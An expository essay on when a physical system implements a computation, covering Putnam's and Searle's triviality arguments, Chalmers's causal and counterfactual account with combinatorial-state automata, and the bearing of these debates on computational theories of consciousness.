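# When does a physical system implement a computation, and could prediction reveal a conscious one?

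## What it means for a physical system to run a computation

Mathematicians define a computation abstractly, as a set of states with rules for moving between them. Implementation is the relation between a physical system and the computation it runs, and philosophers disagree about what that relation is. Computer scientists need some answer, at least to distinguish a calculator from a rock. Philosophers of mind need one more urgently, because many people hold that running the right computation is what makes a system conscious.

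The mathematical theory of computation does not settle when a physical system runs a computation. In the 1930s Alan Turing, Alonzo Church and others worked out which functions an algorithm can compute, but their theorems are about mathematically defined machines. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* distinguishes this abstract computation from concrete computation, which happens in laptops and perhaps in brains, and places the link between them outside the mathematical theory. Some philosophers consider a Turing machine an abstract object, and others consider it only a description. On either view, we still need to explain what a physical system must be like to count as running one.

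Running a computation also differs from having a computational model. A meteorologist can simulate a storm on a computer without the storm being a computer. Shagrir (2022), in *The Nature of Physical Computation*, observes that astrophysicists constantly use computer models, but none of them describes planets or atmospheres as computing. Neuroscientists also simulate the nervous system, but many of them believe that the nervous system itself computes, and only that belief is about implementation.

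### Automata, traces and mappings

Much of the debate uses a simple abstract machine, the finite-state automaton. It has finitely many states and a table that gives the next state for each state. The standard toy example has two states, 0 and 1, and its table sends 0 to 1 and 1 to 0. If it starts at 0, it passes through 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on. The sequence of states in a run is called the trace of that run.

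This machine has no inputs or outputs. Most useful automata have inputs, which are signals from outside, and outputs. Chalmers (2012), in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, specifies such an automaton by its input states, internal states and output states, together with a rule of the form (S, I) → (S′, O′) for every pair of internal state and input. The rule means that if the machine is in state S and receives input I, it goes to state S′ and produces output O′. We can turn the alternating machine into such an automaton by adding a switch with the settings "go" and "stay" as its input and a lamp as its output. It then has four rules, one for each combination of its two internal states and two inputs.

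| State | Input | Next state | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | go | 1 | lamp on |
| 1 | go | 0 | lamp off |
| 0 | stay | 0 | lamp off |
| 1 | stay | 1 | lamp on |

If the switch stays at "go", the trace is 0, 1, 0, 1, the same as for the machine with no switch. A trace therefore does not determine which automaton produced it, because the automaton's table also covers runs that never take place. Chalmers emphasized this point in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996), and several later disputes about implementation stem from it.

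A mapping connects the table to a physical system. It is a rule that assigns the system's states to states of an abstract computation. For an electrical circuit, the mapping might assign every voltage below one volt to 0 and every voltage above two volts to 1. Engineers choose such mappings in advance and build the circuit to fit. The philosophical problem arises when someone takes an object that no one built to compute and looks for a mapping afterwards.

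### The simple mapping account

The most permissive view puts no limit on the mapping. It goes back to papers that Hilary Putnam wrote in the 1960s, and Peter Godfrey-Smith later named it the simple mapping account. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's formulation it has two clauses. A physical system performs a computation just in case:

(i) there is a mapping from the system's physical states to the states of the computation; and

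(ii) the physical changes mirror the computational ones, so that for every transition s1 → s2 in the computation, whenever the system is in a state that maps to s1, it next enters a state that maps to s2.

Clause (i) needs a small change. Physicists usually describe a system with continuous quantities, which give it uncountably many states, while a finite-state automaton has only finitely many. The usual fix is to apply the mapping to groups of physical states, or to a selection of them. For example, "the rock is at temperature T" can stand for the group of states whose exact temperature is at least T and less than T+1.

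The Encyclopedia's example is a rock lying in the early morning sun. Its temperature rises from T to T+1, then T+2, then T+3. If we map T and T+2 to 0, and T+1 and T+3 to 1, the rock's states give the trace 0101. Each 0-state is followed by a 1-state, and the only 1-state with a successor is followed by a 0-state. Both clauses hold for the period in question, so on the simple mapping account the rock has run the alternating machine.

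Nor is the rock limited to that machine. The same four temperatures will serve for others, if one changes the mapping.

| Temperature | Alternating machine | Machine that never changes | Four-state counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | 0 | 0 | A |
| T+1 | 1 | 0 | B |
| T+2 | 0 | 0 | C |
| T+3 | 1 | 0 | D |

On this account the rock runs all three at once. Clause (ii) does rule out some mappings. For example, mapping T and T+1 to 0, and T+2 and T+3 to 1, gives the sequence 0011, in which 0 leads once to 0 and once to 1, and no two-state automaton without input has a table like that. But anyone who wants the rock to run a particular machine can pick another mapping. Putnam argued in 1988 that by this method every ordinary object runs every finite-state automaton without input or output.

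Most people will feel that the rock isn't running the computation and that whoever made up the mapping did the computing. It is harder to say exactly what the rock lacks. Perhaps it lacks the right causation, since the sun drives the changes and the rock's being at T does not. Or the problem may be that the exact temperature shows how far the run has got, which a 0 or 1 alone does not. These two explanations lead to different criteria for running a computation, which give different answers in harder cases than the rock.

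### Computational sufficiency

*Who's Afraid of Unlimited Pancomputationalism?*, a commentary on a recent book about implementation, recommends roughly that we stop trying to separate systems that compute from those that don't, and study how computational notions help working scientists. This seems a reasonable policy for rocks and laptops, as long as nothing else depends on the distinction.

Computational sufficiency is the thesis that implementing the right kind of computation is enough for having a mind. If it is true, what counts as implementing a computation helps determine which physical systems have minds. Chalmers states the thesis in terms of automata, saying that anything that implements an automaton of a certain class has a mind. The version about consciousness in particular is usually called computational functionalism.

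On Chalmers's view, every physical system implements some computation, so a stomach does too. But that computation is not what makes the stomach digest, since a workstation could run the same one without breaking down any food. According to computational sufficiency, though, any system that runs the right computation has a mind.

Suppose that C is a computation that suffices for consciousness, so anything that implements C is conscious. If implementing C requires only that some mapping exists, and such a mapping exists for the rock, then the rock is conscious. One can accept this conclusion, which amounts to an extreme form of panpsychism (the view that mind is everywhere), or reject computational sufficiency, or find a stricter account of implementation. Putnam gave up on computation as a foundation for the theory of mind, while Chalmers looked for a stricter account of implementation.

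John Searle raised a related difficulty. He argued that computation is not intrinsic to physics and that whether a system computes depends on how an observer interprets it. Under a suitable interpretation, he said, his wall was running the word processor WordStar. If computational sufficiency is also true, then whether a brain is conscious depends on someone's interpretation of it. Few people would accept that whether they feel a headache depends on how someone interprets their brain. The view may also lead to a regress, because an interpreter presumably needs a mind, and that mind would need its own interpreter.

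Defenders of computational views have taken the point seriously. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) concedes that symbols are observer-relative when someone outside the system assigns them, and concludes that consciousness must require more than a formal mapping. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) specifies that the computational structure that matters for consciousness must rest on distinctions the system has through its own physical organization, regardless of how a theorist labels them.

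Chalmers accepts computational sufficiency and described it as widely held in cognitive science but quite controversial, which still seems right. Butlin (2026), in *Consciousness and AI*, counts computational functionalism as one of the two leading families of views on whether machines could be conscious. The other is biological naturalism, defended by the neuroscientist Anil Seth, which holds that consciousness requires a living substrate. Integrated information theory fits neither family, since it ties consciousness to properties that are neither computational nor distinctively biological. Searle denied that manipulating symbols is enough for understanding or consciousness. Hubert Dreyfus and Roger Penrose doubted a more basic claim, that computation could reproduce all human abilities.

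*AI and Consciousness* also lists the philosophers Peter Godfrey-Smith and Ned Block among prominent doubters about conscious machines. It reports a 2024 survey in which 70% of 582 AI researchers expected AI consciousness by 2100. This suggests that many of them accept something like computational sufficiency, although they could expect conscious machines for other reasons.

One can take implementation seriously and still reject computational sufficiency for consciousness. In *Introductory Remarks on The Physical Signature of Computation*, Anderson and Piccinini present one of the strictest recent accounts of implementation. They think that cognition involves computation, but that consciousness most likely involves physical qualities as well. In the review *Neal Anderson & Gualtiero Piccinini, The Physical Signature of Computation* (2026), Kersten finds their case about consciousness slightly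 hasty. We can ask what would follow if computational sufficiency were true without taking a side.

### Two questions and four requirements

What distinguishes a real implementation from a spurious one like the rock's? Could we use the same criterion to find a conscious computation where nobody expects one?

The search for a hidden conscious computation arises because a system can run several computations at once. Chalmers gives the example of the computer on his desk, which was running a text editor and a clock program together. An embedded computation is one that a system implements alongside a more obvious one. For example, the electrical activity of a computer calculating a firm's payroll might also implement, under a mapping that no engineer has ever considered, a computation sufficient for consciousness. A criterion strict enough to exclude the rock's computation might include this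 one, or might exclude it for the same reason. Predictive criteria look promising here at first because they test implementation by how well physical and computational states predict each other, or predict the computation's course, and one can measure this without knowing what the system's makers intended.

Four requirements are useful for comparing the candidates. Three are adapted from Piccinini's longer list for theories of physical computation, which Shagrir examines in detail.

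A criterion should be objective, meaning that whether a system implements a given computation is a matter of fact. Observers can still choose their variables and draw boundaries around the system, as scientists in every field do, and they can choose which of its computations to talk about. Shagrir thinks philosophers worry too much about objectivity. He suggests it would be enough if all the computational properties of brains were matters of fact and only some of a laptop's were, since we decide that certain states of a laptop stand for salaries or chess pieces. That may be enough for a theory of computation. A theory of consciousness can also let us decide what the states stand for, but if a laptop could be conscious by implementing C, then whether it implements C cannot be up to us.

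A theory of implementation should produce few false positives. Piccinini wants a theory to exclude planetary systems, hurricanes and digestive systems altogether, because he thinks they do not compute. The question about minds does not require a theory that strict. Chalmers allows every physical object to implement an automaton with a single state, which is harmless because nobody supposes that such an automaton has a mind. It would be a serious error, however, to credit a rock with a computation complex enough to be a candidate for consciousness.

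A criterion for implementation should also avoid false negatives. It should count digital computers and calculators as computing, and Shagrir adds analog computers and the nervous system. He admits that the claim about the nervous system could turn out false, but a theory of computation should at least make sense of it. Believers in computational sufficiency have a further reason to include brains, since human beings are the one case of consciousness that everybody grants. If a criterion implied that brains run no complex computation, the thesis would lose much of its motivation. A criterion that wrongly excludes a strange implementation might also exclude a conscious being.

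Finally, one should be able to apply the criterion to a system whose program is unknown. Neuroscientists already face this problem with the brain. Under most definitions of implementation, one starts with a computation and checks whether a suitable mapping exists. Such a definition could be correct and still give little help with an unfamiliar object, because one would have to guess the computation before searching for a mapping. The philosopher Jack Copeland argued that in the spurious cases, someone picks the computation first and then divides up the object to fit. To give a genuine computational description, he argued, one must identify the physical states and fix the mapping before using the computation to work out what the system will do next. Anyone searching for an unsuspected computation would have to work in this order, without any hint about which physical states to start with.

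## Arguments that every object runs every program

Triviality arguments work much as Copeland's complaint about spurious implementations describes. If we can always divide up an object to fit a computation chosen beforehand, nearly every system implements nearly every computation. Most of these arguments target the simple mapping account. The early ones are closer to suggestions than proofs, but philosophers have since made them rigorous, and some versions still work after the obvious repairs to that account.

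### A pail of water and a wall

Philosophers credit the earliest of these arguments, from the 1970s, to Ian Hinckfuss. According to Shagrir, Hinckfuss pointed out that we can take a bucket of water in the sun to implement the functional organization of a human being if we sort the water's states suitably. So much happens among the water's molecules that some sorting seems bound to fit. But this isn't a proof, and a critic could deny that a suitable sorting exists.

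In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (1990), his presidential address to the American Philosophical Association, Searle claimed that for any program and any sufficiently complex object, there is some description under which the object is running the program. For example, he said the wall behind him was running WordStar, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules had the same structure as WordStar. He repeated the claim in his book *The Rediscovery of the Mind*. Schweizer notes in *Triviality Arguments Reconsidered* (2019) that Searle simply asserted it.

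Copeland later supplied a proof, which Scheutz summarizes in *Do Walls Compute After All?* (1998). We run WordStar on an ordinary computer for some number of steps and record what each register (a small storage cell in the processor) contains at each step. We then choose a part of the wall for each register and, during each interval, label that part with the register's recorded contents for that step. The labels on the wall then go through the same sequence as the registers did.

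Copeland did not conclude that walls run WordStar. All the computing took place in the other machine, and the labels cover only the recorded period, not what the wall would have done if someone had pressed a different key. He therefore required that the labels not be made up after the fact and that they support the right claims about what the system would have done in other circumstances. Scheutz replied, using an extension of Putnam's argument, that even these two conditions are not enough.

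### Putnam's theorem

In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), Putnam claimed to prove that every ordinary open system, meaning any everyday object that outside influences can reach, implements every finite-state automaton. The proof concerns automata without input or output, and it doesn't require a recording from another machine. Chalmers reconstructs it in detail.

Putnam relies on two physical principles. The first, the Principle of Noncyclical Behavior, is that an ordinary system is never in the same maximal state (its total state, specified in perfect detail) at two different times. Putnam argues that every such system receives electromagnetic and gravitational radiation from some natural clock, so something about it is always new. Chalmers suspects there could be exceptions, since signals from several sources might cancel out, but accepts the principle for the sake of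 argument. The second, the Principle of Physical Continuity, is roughly that electromagnetic and gravitational fields don't jump from one point to the next. Putnam uses it only near the end of his argument.

Suppose we want a rock to implement an automaton that alternates between A and B, so that its trace over the seven minutes from 12:00 to 12:07 is ABABABA. We divide the time into one-minute intervals. Let s1 be the set of all maximal states the rock passes through from 12:00 up to, but not including, 12:01. Let s2 be the set for the next minute, and so on up to s7. Putnam defines a physical state a as the disjunction "s1 or s3 or s5 or s7" and a physical state b as the disjunction "s2 or s4 or s6". The mapping sends a to A and b to B.

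| Interval | Set of maximal states | Disjunction | Automaton state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00–12:01 | s1 | a | A |
| 12:01–12:02 | s2 | b | B |
| 12:02–12:03 | s3 | a | A |
| 12:03–12:04 | s4 | b | B |
| 12:04–12:05 | s5 | a | A |
| 12:05–12:06 | s6 | b | B |
| 12:06–12:07 | s7 | a | A |

The noncyclical principle ensures that the mapping is consistent. Suppose the rock were in the same maximal state at 12:00:30 and 12:01:30. That state would belong to both s1 and s2, so the mapping would have to send it to both A and B. This can't happen if no maximal state ever recurs.

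Putnam's recipe works for any automaton without input and for any stretch of time. For a machine that cycles through A, B and C, for example, he can group s1, s4 and s7 as A, s2 and s5 as B, and s3 and s6 as C.

Some critics object that Putnam's states change over time. Chalmers thinks they have misread Putnam, who uses clock times only to pick out the maximal states. A rock that was in one of the s3 states at midnight would still be in a. Others object that disjunctions like a are unnatural. Chalmers finds this objection hard to make precise because he knows of no suitable objective line between natural and unnatural states. The line would have to be objective if having a mind is an objective matter.

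So far the rock has only gone through the right states in the right order. Putnam also wanted to show that being in state a causes the rock to go into state b. He imagined a mathematically omniscient being who knows that the rock is in state a at some moment and knows the conditions at its boundary then. By continuity, this being could work out the rock's maximal state. Given the laws of nature and the later boundary conditions, it could then work out that the rock would go into state b.

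Chalmers objects to letting the being know the later boundary conditions, because these include everything that strikes the rock during the next minute. If a hailstone had hit the rock at 12:03, the rock might have gone into a state other than a or b. He also objects that Putnam has reproduced only one trace of the automaton, not its whole table. Both objections are good, but Chalmers himself found a way around them.

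### A clock and a dial

Suppose we require that a system would move to the right next state however it came to be in its current one, which Chalmers calls the strong conditional. Chalmers shows that a system can meet this requirement for every automaton without input if it has two simple parts, a clock and a dial. The clock reliably passes through a sequence of states whatever happens around it. The dial has as many settings as we like and stays where someone puts it.

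Suppose an automaton has four states, where A leads to B, B leads to A, C leads to D, and D leads to A. If it starts in A, it will never reach C or D, so Putnam's construction gives those states no physical counterpart. If the physical system also has a dial, we can use the dial's second setting to represent C, D and their transitions.

| Clock reading | Dial at 1 (actual run) | Dial at 2 |
|---|---|---|
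| 1 | A | C |
| 2 | B | D |
| 3 | A | A |
| 4 | B | B |

The dial is set to 1, so the system goes through A, B, A, B. If someone had set it to 2, the system would have started in C and gone on to D. Every physical state that maps to A leads to one that maps to B, and the same holds for the rest of the table. The same method works for a larger automaton, though it may need more dial settings. The last clock reading has no successor, so Chalmers assumes a clock with infinitely many states.

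These parts are easy to find. Marks on a rock can serve as a dial, and Chalmers suggests that patterns of radioactive decay might serve as a clock. A slightly weaker form of Putnam's result therefore holds even with counterfactuals included.

Chalmers attributes this result to the use of automata that take no input. Each state of such an automaton has exactly one successor, so its table describes only one or more lines of states that end in loops. He thinks this is far too little structure to describe a mind. A wind-up toy could go through the same sequence of states as a person, but the person would have acted differently in other circumstances.

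### Machines with inputs

Putnam accepted that not everything implements an automaton with inputs and outputs, because we can't interpret inputs and outputs as freely as inner states. A rock, for example, doesn't answer questions. But he argued that any system with the same input-output behavior as an automaton implements that automaton, whatever happens inside the system.

Chalmers uses two machines to illustrate how much this would imply. A zero machine outputs 0 whatever its input. A prime-tester exhaustively calculates whether a given number is prime, but outputs 0 at every step, including the last, whatever the answer. The two behave identically, yet one would expect most zero machines not to be testing for primes.

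Putnam's original method fits the mapping only to the inputs that the system actually receives, so it does not show that the system would follow the program if given other inputs. Chalmers repairs the method by adding an input memory, a part that goes into a different state for every possible sequence of inputs, such as a stored list of the inputs received.

Suppose a zero machine with an input memory receives the number 7 and then blanks. Its memory holds the list "7", then "7, blank", then "7, blank, blank". A prime-tester with the same inputs might divide 7 by 2, then by 3, then by 4. We map each list to the step that the prime-tester would have reached after those inputs. If the number were 9, the lists would be different, and we would map them to steps in the test for 9. A dial accounts for any states that the prime-tester can't reach from its starting state.

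This mapping satisfies all the strong conditionals, so the zero machine implements the prime-tester. Intuitively, the device does no arithmetic, and whoever constructs the mapping does all of it. The list has no effect on the output, but the calculations in a genuine prime-tester have no effect on its output either, which is one reason Chalmers doubted that requiring causal relevance would help. He called the result counterintuitive but thought that we have to accept it for automata of this kind.

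### Why functionalism nearly becomes behaviorism

Behaviorists hold that having a mind means being disposed to behave in certain ways, while functionalists think the inner organization behind the behavior matters too. If Putnam is right that anything with the right behavior implements the right automaton, then functionalism implies behaviorism.

In Chalmers's version, a system needs only a record of its inputs and a dial to implement every automaton that fits its behavior. Two people might behave identically in every situation even though their brains work quite differently. If each carried a video camera to record inputs and a dial in a pocket, they would implement all the same automata that fit their behavior, so they would be mentally alike if minds depend on such automata. It's hard to believe that a camera and a dial could make this difference. A giant lookup table, which lists an output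 for every possible series of inputs, may also implement every automaton that fits its behavior, although Chalmers notes that any real table would be finite and would eventually run out.

Chalmers gives another argument for the same result, one that doesn't require cameras. A theorem in automata theory implies that any two finite-state automata with the same input-output behavior implement a common, simpler automaton with that behavior. If any structure beyond that simpler automaton is irrelevant to a system's mind, then two systems that behave alike have the same mental properties. A functionalist who wants to avoid this conclusion must either reject that assumption or stop describing minds as finite-state automata. Chalmers instead describes them as combinatorial-state automata, whose states have parts that can vary separately.

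### From "everything computes everything" to "computation is trivial"

In *Computation in Context* (2024), Curtis-Trudel divides the general argument into two steps. The first goes from the simple mapping account to unlimited pancomputationalism, the view that every sufficiently sophisticated physical system implements every computational model at once. The second goes from unlimited pancomputationalism to the conclusion that computational descriptions are trivial.

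For the step to pancomputationalism, he uses a construction from logic with the name Push-Through. Let M be a computational model with a set of states and a transition function T_M. Choose equally many groups of physical states, and let f pair each group with one state of M. Now define a transition function T_P on the groups:

T_P(s1) = s2 if and only if T_M(f(s1)) = f(s2).

The groups, together with this function, have exactly the same structure as M. The only physical assumption is that the system has enough states to form the groups. In Curtis-Trudel's reconstruction of the argument, any physical system has infinitely many states in any period. This is an empirical assumption, for which he cites Putnam and others.

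But Push-Through alone does not satisfy the simple mapping account. Suppose a counter goes from A to B to C to D, and we pair the warming rock's T with A, T+1 with C, T+2 with B, and T+3 with D. Because the counter goes from A to B, Push-Through gives a transition from T to T+2, but the rock actually goes from T to T+1. The account requires the system's actual changes to match, so one must also choose the groups to follow its history, as Putnam's construction does.

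Curtis-Trudel then argues that if every object ran every program, knowing that an object runs a particular program wouldn't help us predict what it does. Knowing that a robot runs a certain pathfinding program should help us predict its route, but it can't if the robot also runs every other pathfinding program, including ones that choose different routes. Whatever route the robot takes, we could also find a program afterwards that would have chosen it.

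If every object ran every program, we also couldn't explain a computer's behavior by saying which program it runs. For example, we might say a laptop sorts slowly because it uses selection sort, which takes time proportional to n² for a list of n items, rather than mergesort, which takes time proportional to n log n. That explanation fails if the laptop is running both.

### Which step to deny

Most philosophers deny that everything computes everything, and restrict which mappings between physical and computational states count as implementation. Chalmers requires the mapping to follow causal relations. Piccinini requires a suitable mechanism, Shagrir requires representation, and others appeal to information, naturalness or usefulness. Curtis-Trudel observes that none of these proposals has clearly won.

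*Computational Implementation* (2016) instead rejects the demand for a definition. It treats physical realization as a primitive concept, like cause or person, that we can clarify without giving necessary and sufficient conditions. This undercuts the argument's starting point, which is the simple mapping account taken as a definition. It is less helpful to someone who needs to test an unfamiliar object for a hidden computation.

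Curtis-Trudel and Schweizer both allow that everything may compute everything, and deny that anything terrible follows.

### Curtis-Trudel's appeal to context

Curtis-Trudel compares computing with counting. Gottlob Frege observed that if you hand someone a pile of playing cards and ask for its number, they won't know whether to count cards or packs. The same pile is fifty-two cards and one pack. We could get almost any number by choosing a suitable unit, such as half-cards or thirds of cards. Nobody concludes that counting is trivial, because someone who asks how many cards there are has already settled what to count.

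He thinks a labeling scheme does the same for computation. The scheme groups a system's physical states and assigns a computational state or value to each group. For example, a circuit might output 5 volts if both its inputs are at 5 volts, and otherwise output 0 volts. It computes AND if 5 volts stands for 1 and 0 volts for 0, but OR if we swap the labels. On this view, implementation is a relation between a system, a computation and a labeling scheme. Once we fix the scheme, what the system computes is an empirical question.

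There can be good reasons for choosing one scheme over another. Engineers design circuits to have two stable voltage ranges, so it makes sense to group their states by voltage. Neuroscientists group brain states by features such as spike rates, which rocks don't have. Some scheme will still make a rock compute whatever the visual system does, but it will be useless for explaining vision. Curtis-Trudel concludes that describing Putnam's rock computationally doesn't help us understand it better.

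This is a good answer to the worry about robots and laptops, but it does not settle which systems are conscious, and Curtis-Trudel does not claim that it does. Suppose that implementing C suffices for consciousness. If implementing C under at least one scheme is enough, the rock is conscious. If the scheme has to suit our interests, then whether something is conscious depends on what we want to explain. A pile can be both fifty-two cards and one deck, depending on how we describe it, but whether a rock is in pain should not depend on our description. Curtis-Trudel is neutral on whether some schemes are privileged regardless of anyone's interests. If some are, only implementation under those schemes would matter for consciousness, and we would need a criterion for identifying them, as do the philosophers who restrict the mapping.

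### Schweizer's rejection of computational sufficiency

Schweizer keeps the simple mapping account and gives up computational sufficiency. He presents the bucket argument as a reductio to show where the trouble comes from. His version uses Jerry Fodor's hypothesis that thinking consists of operations on sentences in an inner language. He calls an improved future version of this hypothesis LOT*.

1. This bucket of water does not have a mind.
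2. Implementing the right formal architecture is fundamental to the human brain's being a cognitive system.
3. LOT* is that architecture.
4. There is a mapping from the bucket to LOT*, so the bucket implements it.
5. Any physical system that implements the right architecture has a mind.

It follows that the bucket has a mind, which contradicts premise 1. Most defenders of computational theories reject premise 4. Schweizer rejects premise 5, computational sufficiency, and points out that the other four premises are compatible.

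He argues that premise 5 would be a strange thesis in any other science. Geologists have no simple sufficient condition for being a tectonic plate, and biologists have none for being a brain. He also sees a range of capacities from amoebas through insects and birds to humans, with no sharp line between things with minds and things without them. In his view, being a mind is not an intrinsic property of certain arrangements of matter.

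Computation can still help to explain these capacities. Schweizer uses Godfrey-Smith's example of a Coca-Cola machine. If we model the machine as an automaton, its inputs must be actual coins, its outputs must be actual cans, and its inner states must correspond to the mechanism that connects them. A computational theory of the brain should likewise start from real stimuli and behavior and follow the causal pathways between them. It could then predict what a person will say and what state the brain will be in next. The bucket does nothing that needs a cognitive explanation, so Schweizer readily accepts that it implements LOT*.

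This also answers the charge of behaviorism. Putnam could equate functionalism with behaviorism only because the simple mapping account lets us map any inner program onto whatever happens between input and output. If an explanation has to follow the actual causal pathway, two systems that behave alike can require different explanations. But Schweizer imposes these restrictions only on explanations in cognitive science, and he denies that there is any deep fact about whether a system "really" implements a given computation.

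This is more convincing for cognition than for consciousness. Planning, language and problem-solving plausibly come in degrees, and scientists may reasonably choose how to describe them, but whether an animal is in pain does not seem to depend on what anyone is trying to explain.

One can reject computational sufficiency without accepting the rest of Schweizer's view. Searle also rejects computational sufficiency, but he thinks that having a mind is an intrinsic property that depends on the brain's causal powers. On his view, there is an objective fact about who is conscious, but implementation does not determine it, so finding C hidden in the payroll computer would not show that the computer was conscious.

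Anyone who accepts computational sufficiency, and also holds that consciousness is objective and that rocks lack it, has to deny that every object runs every program. For automata without input, requiring the right counterfactuals is not enough to justify that denial, as the clock and dial example shows.

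## Requiring the right causes and counterfactuals

Chalmers answers Putnam by setting two requirements for a physical system to implement an automaton. The system must be one that would follow the automaton's rules even in situations that never arise, and it must have separate parts corresponding to separate parts of the automaton's state. A system with a clock and a dial can meet the first requirement, so avoiding Putnam's conclusion depends mainly on the second.

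### Strong conditionals

Any definition of implementation contains statements of the form "if the system is in p, it goes into q". Logicians often read "if" in a weak sense, in which such a statement is false only when p occurs and q doesn't follow. In that sense the statement is true of every state that never occurs, so an automaton's unvisited states would place no constraint on the rock at all. The strong conditionals that Chalmers requires also cover what the system would do if it were in p. For automata without input, he arrives at this definition:

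A physical system implements the automaton during a period if there is a mapping f from its physical states onto the automaton's states such that, for every transition P → Q in the table, if the system is in a state p with f(p) = P, this causes it to go into a state q with f(q) = Q.

The word "onto" means that every state in the table must have a physical counterpart.

Putnam's rock fails this test because outside events could have kept it from entering b, and because computational states the run never reaches have no physical counterparts. We could pick unused physical states to stand for two unvisited states, C and D, but we would have no reason to expect the one standing for C to lead to the one standing for D.

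Putnam had already replied to a similar objection, that the rock might have gone into b even if it had not been in a. He said that philosophers explain such claims by comparing possible worlds by their similarity to ours, and that this similarity is vaguer than the notion it is meant to explain. Chalmers answers that his conditionals need no such comparison because they cover all, or perhaps most, situations in which the system is in p. The law of gravity is much the same, since it covers any two masses, not only those that meet between 12:00 and 12:07 today.

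The words "or perhaps most" leave open which environments we may exclude. Scheutz points out that a PC stops working correctly in a strong magnetic field, so even real computers don't satisfy the conditionals in every environment. Chalmers allows us to exclude extraordinary circumstances. We can look up a PC's ordinary operating conditions in its manual, but an unfamiliar object has no manual, and we can't call a circumstance extraordinary just because it disrupts the computation we hoped to find.

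Scheutz's argument that walls compute depends on this doubt about counterfactuals. He treats the wall's boundary as its input and the wall's interior as its inner state. During each interval, he labels the boundary with the character the automaton is reading and the interior with the state the table prescribes. This works for any input string, but each string needs new labels. He says the counterfactual requirement is therefore satisfied vacuously, because without labels it isn't clear what we are asking about the wall. Chalmers's definition rules this out because it requires a single mapping to cover all the inputs. Scheutz concludes only that we need a better theory of implementation, though he doubts that any mere correlation between physical and abstract states can provide one.

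### States with parts

The state of a combinatorial-state automaton is a list of components, [S1, S2, …, Sn]. Each component has finitely many possible values, which Chalmers calls substates. The components are like the squares on a Turing machine's tape, each holding one symbol. Inputs and outputs can be lists too. Each component has a rule that determines its next substate from the whole current state and input.

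Chalmers's condition for implementing such an automaton is as follows. There must be a way to divide the system's internal states into physical substates [s1, s2, …, sn], and a mapping from these to the automaton's substates, with similar mappings for inputs and outputs. For every transition

([I1, …, Ik], [S1, …, Sn]) → ([S1′, …, Sn′], [O1, …, Om]),

if the system is in a state that maps to [S1, …, Sn] and receives an input that maps to [I1, …, Ik], this must cause it to enter a state that maps to [S1′, …, Sn′] and produce an output that maps to [O1, …, Om]. Chalmers also stipulates that each component must correspond to a distinct physical region.

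Here is a small example without input or output. It has three components, A, B and C, each of which is 0 or 1. At every step A takes B's old value and B takes A's old value. C becomes 1 if A and B were both 1, and otherwise becomes 0. We could build this as a circuit with a wire for each component, where a voltage below one volt counts as 0 and a voltage above two volts counts as 1. The circuit must satisfy eight strong conditionals:

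| If [A, B, C] were | it would next be |
|---|---|
| [0, 0, 0] | [0, 0, 0] |
| [0, 0, 1] | [0, 0, 0] |
| [0, 1, 0] | [1, 0, 0] |
| [0, 1, 1] | [1, 0, 0] |
| [1, 0, 0] | [0, 1, 0] |
| [1, 0, 1] | [0, 1, 0] |
| [1, 1, 0] | [1, 1, 1] |
| [1, 1, 1] | [1, 1, 1] |

If the circuit starts at [1, 0, 0], it alternates between that state and [0, 1, 0] forever. The other six rows describe what it would do if someone changed the voltage on one or more wires.

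When a component depends on only a few others, Chalmers lets us state the conditionals locally. In this circuit:

- If B were 0, A would next be 0, and if B were 1, A would next be 1.
- If A were 0, B would next be 0, and if A were 1, B would next be 1.
- If A and B were both 1, C would next be 1. For each of the other three combinations of A and B, C would next be 0.

Suppose we treat three clocks as this circuit, placing them in separate regions and starting them all at 1. Odd readings of the first clock count as A = 1 and even readings as A = 0. Odd readings of the second count as B = 0 and even readings as B = 1. Every reading of the third counts as C = 0. The clocks then repeat the circuit's sequence of [1, 0, 0], [0, 1, 0], [1, 0, 0] and so on. But if someone had set the second clock to 2 at the start, B would have been 1, and the circuit would have made A 1 at the next step. The first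 clock would still have moved to 2, making A 0. Relabeling its readings wouldn't fix this, because the first clock doesn't respond to the others.

A combinatorial-state automaton can't compute anything that an ordinary finite-state automaton can't. If we gave each of the eight lists above a single name, such as "state 5", we would have an ordinary automaton with eight states. The two kinds of automaton differ in what a physical system needs in order to implement them. Chalmers thinks that very few physical systems have enough interacting parts of the right kind to implement a complex combinatorial-state automaton, so he considers these automata better candidates for describing minds.

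Combinatorial states also help with a case that is awkward for automata with inputs. A person who is blind, deaf and completely paralyzed may have no working inputs or outputs, but surely has a mind. With combinatorial states, we can describe the person's brain without inputs or outputs and still have plenty of structure, because there are facts about what would happen if a given neuron were in a different state.

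### Why each component needs its own region

Without the region rule, the new condition would be no stricter than the old one. Given any system that implements the eight-state version of the circuit, we can define "A = 1" as the disjunction of all the physical states that map to a list beginning with 1, and define the other substates in the same way. Every row of the table then holds. Since a clock and a dial can implement the eight-state version, they would implement the three-component version too.

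Sprevak (2012), in *Three Challenges to Chalmers on Computational Implementation*, makes the same point with prime numbers. We can replace a list of substates with the single number 2^S1 × 3^S2 × 5^S3, so that [1, 0, 1] becomes 10 and [0, 1, 0] becomes 3. No two lists share a number, so we can recover the list from the number. Unless something physical makes the components independent, the list is just another notation for a single state. Sprevak considers this independence the most important element of Chalmers's account, but thinks separate regions are neither necessary nor sufficient for it.

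Separate physical locations don't seem to be necessary for a computation's components, because ordinary devices can keep components distinct in other ways. A system could store several values in the same region as vibrations of different frequencies, as AM radio signals of different frequencies share the same space. Some early computers stored data as pulses traveling through a tube of mercury and distinguished the pulses by their timing.

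Chalmers himself raises a more familiar case, virtual memory. A program may treat a number as always being at the same address, while the computer moves it to wherever there is free space and keeps a pointer to its current location. The number doesn't stay in one physical region, so the rule appears to imply that the computer isn't implementing the program. Chalmers suggests either finding a more flexible condition of independence or defining implementation in two stages. In the first stage, the computer implements, under the usual conditions, a more complicated automaton whose components are the physical memory cells and the pointers. In the second, we show mathematically that this automaton is related in the right way to the simpler one the programmer had in mind.

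The two-stage definition works well for virtual memory, because following a pointer is easy and the pointer is in the machine. But we have to limit which mathematical relations are allowed. If any decoding of the complicated automaton's states were acceptable, the decoding could do all the computing, as Putnam's mapping did. A search for a hidden computation would depend heavily on where we set that limit.

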